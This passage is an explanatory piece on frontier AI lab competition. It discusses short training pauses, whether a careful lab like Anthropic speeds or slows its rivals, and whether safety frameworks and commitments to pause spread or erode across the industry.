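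AI companies can make short delays on their own, although Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic postponed a model by six weeks in November, without any sign that either lost its place at the frontier. A lab that stopped for a year would take a much larger risk.

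The argument for staying ahead would be stronger if a lab could show that it was more careful than its rivals, used its lead to take precautions, and didn't make the others go faster. Anthropic has some evidence on the first two points. It scores higher than its rivals in independent ratings, though much of the difference comes from governance and disclosure, and it has held back several models. But in April 2023, a year after withholding the first Claude, it was telling investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day.

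The effect on rivals is the hardest to establish. Labs compete for researchers, chips and investment, so a careful lab might slow others down by taking some of these. It might also speed them up by showing them what is possible, as GPT-3 did. Carlsmith felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would do so. Without such a stopping point, the argument that rivals are worse can justify continuing however dangerous the work becomes.

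### Do safety methods spread?

A careful lab could offset some of the extra competition if other labs adopted its safety methods. Training from human feedback spread widely, but it probably would have even if nobody had cared about safety, because it made models more useful. Its spread is therefore weak evidence that labs will copy a safety method that costs them money without making their models more useful.

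Safety frameworks are a better test because they commit companies to restrictions and do little for customers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced the frameworks OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote soon afterwards, though pressure from regulators may also explain them.

Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could match it at similar or lower cost. It does not commit to delaying a model to do so. This policy should help inexpensive methods spread, such as better ways to monitor AI agents, but expensive ones would need a different incentive.

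Weaker standards can also spread. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already loosened its framework, but a company that wants to do the same now can point out that even the lab best known for safety refused to stop alone.
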